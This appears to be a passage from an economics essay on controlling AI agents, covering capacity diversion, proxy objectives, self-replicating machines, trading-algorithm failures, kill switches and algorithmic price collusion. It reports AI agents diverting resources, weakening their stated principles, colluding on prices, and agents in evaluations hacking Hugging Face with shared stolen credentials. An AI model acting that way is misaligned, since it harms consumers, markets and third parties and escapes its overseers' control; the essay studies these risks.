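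In the earlier illustration with no common risk, one controller that directed every firm's agents would divert 0.41 of the capacity, compared with 0.25 for independent agents. Wages fall in both cases, which gives independent agents a reason to do useful work but partly rewards the controller for diversion. The firms' savings come out of workers' pay, so people as a whole gain nothing from them.

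A large controller also has a reason to be careful, because a disaster would reduce the profits of all its clients at once, so it bears more of the common loss. If diversion adds enough to the risk, this outweighs the savings on wages, and the controller diverts less than independent agents would. Concentration therefore increases both the share of harm that a decision-maker bears and its power over prices.

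### What the results depend on

In the model, owners cannot enforce how their agents use capacity. If they could prevent diversion completely, there would be no misuse for prices to discourage, and owners would buy the right amount of AI. Most real firms can probably prevent some diversion but not all of it. Claudius, for instance, needed a person to approve each purchase, but that would not show anyone how an agent spends its computing time.

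The agent's interest in profit matters even more. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about profit because revenue pays for its computing. If the agent in the illustration gave profit half as much weight, with no common risk, the effect would be the same as setting m to 0.5, and it would divert 0.48 of the capacity. With a tenth of the weight, it would divert 0.93. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages, because a price can influence a system only through something the system values.

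*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit some of what people want. The paper describes the world by attributes, such as health or leisure, and assumes that people want more of each. A machine optimises a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could trade a little more of it for an attribute the proxy counts.

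Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and none can fall below zero. The system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designers' total falls from 20 to 14.1.

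The loss in this case has a limit, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can end up arbitrarily badly off if the attributes missing from the proxy can keep falling and no gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited loss of one attribute. They propose that people revise the proxy at regular intervals as they see where resources are going. Under the theory's assumptions this makes people better off, but it requires someone who can see what is missing and is willing to change the objective.

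The wage effect would also disappear if AI could produce everything without workers. Partial automation, however, can reduce diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, the share of tasks that require people falls from 65 to 55 per cent, and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. Wages fall by about 11 per cent and restrain the agents less, but useful AI work becomes more rewarding because it can replace people in more tasks. This comparison keeps the amount of AI fixed, and firms that bought more of it could undo that reduction in diversion.

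### Numbers from language models

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models to assess an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, and versions of Grok and Gemini, and each gave three assessments. Pinter asked how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would survive that loss.

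The central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of a common loss. Each of the twelve answers produces a single outcome. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

This is weak evidence that diversion is low in practice, because it relies on language models' guesses about how often AI agents misbehave, not on measurements. As Pinter points out, low diversion was largely an input, which the models supplied in answer to the first question. The models also disagreed about what counted as diversion. Some meant an agent manipulating tests inside its own firm, and others meant actions that affect shared systems.

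Two of the same models' 36 scenarios are much worse, and imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter also found a combination of values that allows several outcomes. All the values are within the ranges that one model gave, though no model gave that combination. The feedback is small at the central values, but the survey does not show how confident we can be in those values.

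### When competition selects the AI

In Pinter's model, an agent's objective never changes, but competition might change objectives over time if systems with some objectives spread faster than others. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how it splits its output, and the machines it makes carry copies of that software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and then produces consumer goods. Occasionally, a copying error creates a machine that makes more than one replacement.

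People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, and they can unplug it. Whether they restrain the faulty machines depends on what they know when they buy one. If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies. A firm that owns such a machine then cannot profit by having it make copies, so it supplies less electricity and the design dies out. But if all machines sold for the same price, the faulty ones would spread even though buyers could recognise them.

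If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all of them get the same price and the same amount of electricity. Those that make more copies of themselves come to outnumber the rest, and eventually the economy produces only machines and people consume nothing. This happens even though every firm is still trying to make a profit and people can still switch the machines off.

Ely and Szentes prove that even very little uncertainty leads to this result. In their intermediate case, buyers see the number of copies a machine's producer made, plus a random error. Suppose, for example, that the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, and that its probability falls in a straight line from a peak at no error to zero at those limits. Suppose also that buyers destroy all the copies whenever the figure they see is higher than an efficient machine could produce.

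If a machine makes 1.05 copies of itself, buyers detect the fault 12.5 per cent of the time, and the machine's numbers shrink by about 8 per cent in each generation. If it makes 1.01 copies, they detect the fault only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its numbers grow by about 0.5 per cent in each generation and double in roughly 140 generations. Small faults are the dangerous ones because, as a fault gets smaller, the chance of detecting it falls faster than the advantage it gives.

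This proof depends on the shape of the uncertainty as well as the amount, because it requires large errors to be very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detectable 5 per cent of the time, and buyers this strict could keep its numbers down.

The model also assumes that people cannot change the software, whereas real developers retrain and replace theirs. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich criticise Dan Hendrycks's related argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They reply that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that the argument is not compelling as it stands. Machines that copy themselves exactly and nobody can edit are close to the Darwinian extreme.

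### AI agents that refuse to trade

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes all human control. AI agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and they must trade with one another to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that give less expand faster, and new farms inherit the written principles of the farm that acquired them. The only check on selfish agents is that others can refuse to trade with them.

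Chassang ran this economy with 100 farms for 100 rounds, using OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna to make the decisions. The agents also revised their principles after every round. Chassang did ten runs with each set of starting principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
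| Also refuse partners who do not promise to share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| As above, but relax the rules when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Refusing to trade with selfish partners helped humans. Stricter rules raised the share that humans received, but they also blocked many productive trades, so humans got hardly any more beer. Strict agents also had trouble recovering once selfish agents became established. If strict agents give away half their beer and trade only with one another, they grow faster than selfish agents only when they make up more than two-thirds of the population. If agents also occasionally change type at random, a population of ten will, in the long run, consist entirely of strict agents about 0.2 per cent of the time.

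The more flexible agents in the last row did better because they did not sacrifice their own growth when few others were sharing, but sharing still declined over time in every version. The agents usually weakened their principles, added conditions to them, or replaced them with advice about seeds and growth, and rarely dropped them outright. Forty of the 100 farms change hands in every round, which speeds up these changes, so the simulation is weak evidence of how quickly real systems would drift.

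Real agents may spread habits without making copies of themselves. Chassang discusses an incident in July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI evaluations hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents shared stolen credentials and attack methods on an improvised message board. A later agent accepted an earlier one's mistaken account of how their task was scored, then organised hundreds of others. At least one agent called the attack unethical and declined to join. Reports on the incident give no sign that agents created full copies of themselves, so Chassang compares what happened to the spread of ideas.

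In the farming economy, agents can read each other's principles before they trade. Real firms may be reluctant to reveal so much about their systems, and it would be hard to check that an agent follows its stated principles in every decision. Chassang adds that agents can discipline one another only while production is spread among many of them. A single system that grew both the hops and the barley would have no trading partner that could refuse to deal with it.

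## Operators who can stop the system

Whoever runs a system can switch it off without waiting for a price to move or a trading partner to refuse. If the operator's share of the harm from the system's mistakes, s, is close to 1, stopping it is nearly always worthwhile once the fault is obvious. The chance that the operator notices in time, p, is uncertain.

Three failures in financial markets give some idea of p, because regulators later reconstructed them from trading records. The programs were much simpler than a modern AI agent, followed fixed rules, and did not hide anything or resist a shutdown. This should have made them easier for people to control, yet in all three cases people reacted after most of the damage had been done.

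### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A US fund manager decided to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it could have sold them as one block, given the job to a broker or managed the sale by hand. It chose a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

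The program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, but volume also rises when short-term traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If short-term traders then raised volume to 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500, even if no new investor wanted to buy. The same fund manager had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

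The timings below come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and from the joint report that two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released that September.

| Time in New York (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41 | High-speed trading firms, which had been buying, start to sell. The E-mini falls about 3 per cent in four minutes. |
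| 2:45:13 | Over the next 14 seconds, these firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds. The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 2:51 | The program stops, having sold into a rising market. |

The people who ran the program could see the price falling and had 13 minutes to switch it off before the pause, but nobody did. They received worse prices for the contracts they sold near the bottom, though other investors bore much of the damage.

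The exchange's computers ended the fall by pausing trading under a rule that people had written earlier. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the rally that followed. CME has an interest in defending its safeguard, but the CFTC's data support its account. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause.

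People did stop their trading programs in the market for individual shares, and this made matters worse. Many firms had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far too fast, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. According to the joint report, they were unsure whether their price data were correct, whether exchanges would later cancel the day's trades, and whether some disaster had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but with volume at nearly ten times its usual level, they could keep up with only some of their shares.

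Each firm's decision was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders to sell then met only "stub quotes", token offers at absurd prices that firms post when they don't want to trade. Some investors sold shares in large companies for a penny, and others paid $100,000 for a single share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. An operator that stops its own system can therefore check that system but make the trouble in the wider market worse.

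### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, installed new code on the computers that sent its customers' orders to the market. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reports that a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders switched it back on. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

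The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to Knight staff, starting around 8 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened. They named the old function and described an error, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms, so people had to notice problems themselves. While looking for the cause, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This switched on the old function on those servers too, which produced more bad orders.

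The orders continued for about 45 minutes. Courthouse News reports that Knight sent more than 4 million of them while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded over 397 million shares. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, in 80 companies, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. After stopping the program, Knight still had to sell the shares it owned and buy back the ones it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the orders ran.

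Knight had about as strong a motive to intervene as an operator could have. The loss forced it to seek emergency funding, and within a year it had merged with a competitor. Its $12 million fine was less than 3 per cent of what the mistake had already cost, so a bigger fine would probably not have made the staff act faster that morning. They had no quick way to identify the fault and no written instructions for such an emergency.

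### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The third failure began when a trader at Citigroup in London, who wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million, mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units. This created an order worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. UK regulators described the case in 2024, when they fined Citigroup's London trading business about £62 million.

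The order produced a pop-up with 711 warning messages, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling down. The system let the trader dismiss all the messages without reading the rest, and the trader did so. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order outright. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that would sell the shares in small portions over the rest of the day.

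The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and share prices had briefly dropped in several European countries. The bank lost about $48 million. The regulators also found that its staff took too long to pass on internal alerts about the trades.

The program had sold less than 1 per cent of what it received. It sold slowly because large orders usually get better prices that way, and this happened to give the trader time to correct the mistake. If it had traded as fast as Knight's program, cancelling after 15 minutes would have done far less good.

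### Why people react late

Knight's staff had 90 minutes of warning before the market opened, so speed was only part of the problem. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement in place of one's own checks *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found this bias in students carrying out tasks in a simulated cockpit. Students with a computer aid that was usually right were worse at noticing events it didn't flag than students with no aid. Some also followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments were correct and contradicted it.

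Citigroup's trader had the opposite problem, because the machine did flag the mistake. *Alert fatigue* is the habit of ignoring warnings after seeing too many that didn't matter. Suppose a trading desk gets 200 alerts a day and each takes three minutes to check, which adds up to ten hours of work for one person. If only one alert in 10,000 shows a serious fault, someone who checked them all would work for 50 days on average before finding one. That person might understandably skip most of the checks, and would then probably miss the serious alert. An operator can improve p by sending fewer and better warnings, even if this means dropping some that are occasionally useful.

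A needless stop also costs money. Suppose a trader suspects a fault that would lose $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's rate. Stopping now would cost $1 million in lost business if there is no fault, while spending another minute on checks would cost $10 million if there is one. The trader should stop immediately if the chance of a fault is above about 9 per cent. If the fault would lose only $100,000 a minute, that threshold would rise to about 91 per cent.

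Fast losses therefore justify stopping on weak evidence. But a trader who stops the system whenever the chance of disaster is just above 9 per cent will make about ten needless stops for every useful one. Managers may see the cost of the needless stops more clearly than the disaster the useful one prevented, so a trader who expects blame will wait for better evidence.

That evidence may be especially hard to get from an AI. Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in the 2024 speech that a person would struggle to tell a model's error from a correct response to an obscure pattern in prices. A sudden switch from buying to selling could be either. Knight's staff knew that their firm had no reason to buy billions of dollars of shares, but the operator of a successful AI trader may be used to good trades that no one can explain.

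### Programmers told to double their output

Software development provides some evidence that people can oversee much more AI work without an obvious drop in quality. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes (pull requests) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

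If reviewers had started to approve everything, we would expect more bad changes to get through and the share of reversals to rise. The result therefore counts against the view that a large volume of machine output must overwhelm human control. But reversals only measure the faults that somebody notices and decides to undo. Even if the share stays the same, twice as many changes means twice as many reversals. If 2 per cent of changes are reversed, developers must undo 20 out of 1,000 changes and 40 out of 2,000.

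Programmers also have two advantages over traders. A proposed change can wait for days without taking effect, so a reviewer with too much work can let the queue grow. And programmers can usually restore the old version if a change turns out badly, whereas Knight had to buy and sell real shares to get out of its mistakes. It would be a stretch to conclude from this firm's programmers that people could supervise twice as many trades.

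### Stops that people decide on in advance

When a fault moves too fast for anyone to judge it, people can still decide beforehand what the system may do. A *pre-trade limit* is an automatic check on each order before it reaches the market. A soft limit, such as Citigroup's pop-up, requires the trader to confirm the order, while a hard limit rejects it and can't be overridden by the trader. Citigroup had some hard limits, but none that would have rejected the whole order because of its total size.

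US regulators had required such controls since 2010. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the market access rule aims to protect other traders and the market as well as the firm. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had inadequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether they worked. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order, and the account ended the morning at more than 3,000 times the limit.

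A *kill switch* cancels a system's outstanding orders and stops it from sending new ones. A person can press it, or a computer can trigger it when losses or orders reach a set level. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves aberrantly. An automatic switch would have suited Knight better than a manual one, since its staff could see the holdings grow but spent the time looking for the cause. If Knight had had a rule to stop first and investigate afterwards, its staff would not have had to choose between the two.

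Someone other than the operator could hold the kill switch. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that authorities could cut an AI agent off from payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT. Without a way to pay, the agent could do little in today's economy. This could work even if the operator was careless or unwilling to act, but the authorities would need to know which payments came from the agent. If it paid through a person's account, they might have to cut off the person too.

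*Circuit breakers* stop trading for everyone. Under current US rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 during the day normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent can halt it again, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. Exchanges also pause trading in single shares that move too quickly, under rules that regulators added after the flash crash.

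A market-wide pause avoids the problem firms faced in 2010. A firm that stops trading alone reduces the number of buyers, and it may worry that others will sell first. When everyone stops together, nobody gains by rushing to sell, and traders have time to check whether the bad news is real. Five seconds was enough in the E-mini market because much of the trading was automatic. People who need to read the news and consult a manager would need longer.

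People choose all these controls before a fault occurs, without the pressure of a falling price, so they have time to consult others and test the result. But they have to guess what a fault will look like. A limit set too high takes effect after most of the damage is done, while one set too low blocks ordinary business, and staff may look for ways around it.

Thresholds can work badly, as they did in China in January 2016. The country's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. The rule closed the market on its first day, and three days later closed it again within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone who feared being stuck with shares overnight had a reason to sell at once after the first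 pause. Bad news was also pushing prices down that week, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the falls.

One firm's limits can also trigger another's. Many traders use stop-loss limits, which sell an asset automatically once its price has fallen by a certain amount. Hall warned that if many firms set similar limits, the first sales lower the price enough to trigger the next. A stop-loss limit protects its owner at the expense of whoever still holds the asset, whereas a pre-trade limit only blocks new orders. An AI that learned where other firms' limits were might profit from triggering them. Hall also raised the possibility that a trading AI could learn to amplify shocks because unstable markets offered it the largest profits.

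### How much control firms give to AI in 2026

Most financial firms still closely control their AI agents. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, asked firms how much freedom they gave their agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results from October. Firms could report more than one type of use.

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
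|---|---|
| Agents support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Agents act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Agents have conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Agents have broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey counts firms, so it does not show how much money the agents handle. An agent with broad autonomy might sort documents, while a restricted one might trade. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) gives a better idea of trading. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

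Breeden said that as agents do more, relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind. Breeden suggested looking at whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another idea was to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives.

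The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI over the past year, though it has not reported an AI-driven crisis. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no current risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) from November still describes the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions as limited. But the committee noted recent incidents in which agents had acted against their developers' intentions, and concluded that firms would have to adapt how they involve humans as agents became faster and more independent.

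The committee asked for better *traceability*, so that firms could identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. This would have helped Knight's staff, who could see the trades but not where they came from. It would be even more useful in a firm with hundreds of agents, where switching off the wrong one wastes time and switching off all of them could stop the business.

In a 2024 speech, Hall said that trading programs should have internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that managers should answer for what the programs do. Managers are responsible even if a complex model behaves differently from the simplified explanation they relied on, because they chose that model over a simpler one. This rule makes managers bear more of the harm, which gives them more reason to pay for monitoring.

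Hall also described a safer way to use AI, which some firms already followed. They used neural networks to look for profitable patterns, then put those patterns into simpler, more predictable trading programs. That would make faults easier to recognise, but would not be enough by itself. The programs in all three failures were simple, and each did damage because it lacked a suitable limit.

### Crises that move faster than people

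The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI will make crises faster and more severe. When bad news arrives, a bank can stay in the market and perhaps buy assets cheaply, or it can sell. Staying is profitable if the other banks stay, but if they sell, the first to sell loses least, so each bank tries to work out what the others will do.

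In a financial crisis, people take time to collect information, decide what to do and trade, and a central bank can use that time to lend money or reassure the market. AI systems can do all three much faster, and they may reach the same decision if they have learned from similar data. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks to develop could then take minutes or hours.

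AI might also calm smaller shocks. If the systems quickly classify bad news as unimportant, they will buy from anyone who panics, and prices will recover sooner. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday price swings this way but make extreme ones worse. This would be a problem for human operators, because a long quiet period builds trust in the system and gives staff little practice in stopping it.

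One proposal for central banks resembles a circuit breaker. Central banks usually prefer to judge each emergency as it comes, but that may take too long. They could instead commit in advance to lend under set conditions, so that help would start automatically. But banks might take more risks if they knew exactly when help would come.

The argument is mainly theoretical, and nobody has yet seen a banking crisis led by AI agents. In its November assessment, the Bank of England accepts an important part of it, that even agents that do what their owners want could respond to the same information in the same way, move deposits or investments quickly, and leave firms and authorities less time to react. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported similar concerns from Hall that month: trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile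 and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

The Bank of England has begun to test some of this in simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the work focuses on herding, in which many agents sell together and make a fall worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Simulated agents may behave differently from those that firms build with their own money at stake, but a regulator can use them to test a circuit breaker without closing a real market.

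Human traders still expect to stay in charge for a while. Hall's account of the market gives a reason to doubt that this will last. Investors move their money to whoever earns the most, so wherever AI does better, human traders lose their funding and leave. Hall saw this happen in trading on new economic data, where people once competed to click first but it no longer makes sense to try. A firm may still keep someone to watch the machine, but in an emergency it would also need people who could take over the trading. In 2010 firms still had such people, but they could keep up with only some of the shares they traded.

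## Operators who profit from the proxy

In the trading failures, operators lost their own money and had only minutes to react. A landlord who sets rents with pricing software has much more time, because the software recommends rents daily and the landlord can reject them. But if the rent is too high, the tenants pay the difference and the landlord collects it, so the landlord has little reason to intervene.

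A *supracompetitive* price is one higher than competition would produce. Firms can reach such prices by forming a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. In *algorithmic collusion*, separate pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea to around 2015.

### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each earns $10 a day while both keep the price high. If one undercuts the other, it earns $16 that day. The other shop then cuts its price too, and both earn $4 a day for two days before they return to the high price. The first shop earns $24 over three days instead of $30, so undercutting doesn't pay. If its rival took a day longer to respond, the first shop would earn $40 over four days, the same as if it had left the price alone. Fast software can therefore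 keep prices high, because it leaves a shop little time to profit from undercutting.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple algorithms could learn this pattern by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, in which an algorithm keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. After charging price a in situation s, it updates that entry:

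new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

- α is the weight it gives to the latest round.
- δ is the value it puts on a dollar in the next round, compared with a dollar now.

The situation was the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. Each algorithm usually chose the price with the highest entry, but at first it often tried other prices at random.

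After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two such algorithms typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. Two algorithms that had merely failed to find the competitive price would have had no reason to react like that.

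Few firms could afford hundreds of thousands of rounds of bad prices, but language models don't need them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models told only to make a profit reached supracompetitive prices within a few hundred rounds. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents charged less when reminded that a lower price usually sells more, though still more than the competitive price. In their written plans, agents often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war.

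Language models can also divide a market among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated firms chose how much of several products to make. The firms could remember past rounds but could not talk to one another, and they came to specialise in different products.

Most of these tests used identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real firms differ, and that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the two-shop example, undercutting gains $6 today and loses $6 on each of the next two days. A shop profits from this if δ + δ² is less than 1, which means δ below about 0.62, and one shop that impatient is enough to start a price war.

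### Trading algorithms that hold back

Algorithms can collude in financial markets as well, by trading less than they would if they competed. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 111, and each unit they buy raises the price by 2. If each buys one unit, the price goes to 104 and each makes 7. If each buys two, the price goes to 108 and each makes only 6. But if one buys two and the other buys one, the first makes 10 and the second makes 5. Both do better if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy two because that earns more whatever the other does.

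Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with informed AI speculators and found that the speculators learned to limit their trading. Their 2025 version describes two ways this happens.

The first is a *price trigger*, which resembles the response to undercutting. Each trader can infer from a price of 104 that the other bought only one unit, and from a price of 106 that somebody bought more. The algorithms learn to trade aggressively for a while after a price like 106, which makes buying more unprofitable. This works only if there is little *noise*, meaning random trading by other people. If noise often moves the price by 5 in either direction, traders can infer very little from a price of 106. The trigger also requires many investors who mostly ignore information about the asset's value.

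When there is a lot of noise, a bias in how the algorithms learn leads both to settle on small trades over time. Large trades have more variable results, so an algorithm is more likely to get a run of poor results from them by chance. It then lowers its estimate of what large trades earn and stops making them, so an estimate that is too low never gets corrected. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the algorithm keeps making those trades and updating the estimate from the results. In slides for the European Central Bank, Goldstein called the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

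Either way, the operators earn more, while other investors trade in a market where prices contain less information and large orders are harder to fill. An operator who examined the biased algorithm would find a fault, but fixing it would reduce the profits of every firm that used the algorithm. In later work that Goldstein also presented, algorithms that could plan ahead traded together to create bubbles, then sold together and caused crashes.

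The financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion". In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers deny any agreement or intent. Whether there is an agreement doesn't change who gains and who loses, but it affects whether a court can intervene.

These results come from simulations, and Goldstein adds that early theoretical work suggests human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases. If so, human traders could take some of the extra profit.

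### Petrol stations in Germany

Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record listed the buyers, so the researchers inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often and responding faster to its rivals.

Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed about the same if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study, and the increase began about a year after the second station adopted.

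The delay fits the idea that the algorithms had to learn. Isolated stations had no increase, which also suggests that the software reduced competition, because better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too. But the researchers couldn't look inside the software, and they may have misidentified some of the stations that used it.

### RealPage and American rents

In American rental housing, people approved many of the prices themselves. The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. The amended complaint, available on GovInfo, quotes company documents and testimony, but no court has ruled on its allegations.

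According to the complaint, two RealPage products covered about 3 million flats. Every night they calculated a rent for each type of flat in a building, using private data about rivals' leases. They would not recommend a rent below a minimum taken from competing buildings, but they could recommend one above the maximum. If rivals' rents rose, the software recommended an increase even when the building was filling up as planned. Landlords who used RealPage's advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change their leasing agents' commissions to match.

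The property manager was a human in the loop. Each morning the manager could accept the software's recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. RealPage made accepting much easier. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each, which a RealPage adviser reviewed. If the manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the adviser took the dispute to the manager's boss.

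RealPage also encouraged landlords to let the software accept its own recommendations. By default, the software could accept changes of up to 3 per cent a day or 8 per cent a week. RealPage trained advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch this feature on with a limit of zero, so that they would later only have to agree to raise it.

Landlords still changed many of the recommendations. RealPage counted one as accepted if the final rent was within 1 per cent of it, and by that measure landlords accepted 40 to 50 per cent between January 2017 and June 2023. But more than 85 per cent of rents were within 5 per cent of the recommendation, a difference of up to $100 on a rent of $2,000. Managers therefore seem to have adjusted the recommendations more often than they ignored them, though some would have chosen a similar rent without the software.

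Some landlords understood how the system worked. The Justice Department quoted one who liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data, and who added, "That's classic price fixing."

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the changes the settlement required.

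| Feature | Before, as the government alleged | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Data for daily recommendations | Included rivals' private data | Public data and the owner's own, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training the models | Included rivals' recent leases | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Limits on recommended rents | Firm minimum, flexible maximum | Equal flexibility in both directions, set by the landlord |
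| Overrides | Managers had to justify them to an adviser | RealPage may not impede them, or reward landlords for accepting |
| Automatic acceptance | RealPage set default limits and pushed landlords to widen them | Each landlord sets the limits |

Dixon (2026) reported in May that a federal judge had approved RealPage's deal with the DOJ (*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina is continuing its own case.

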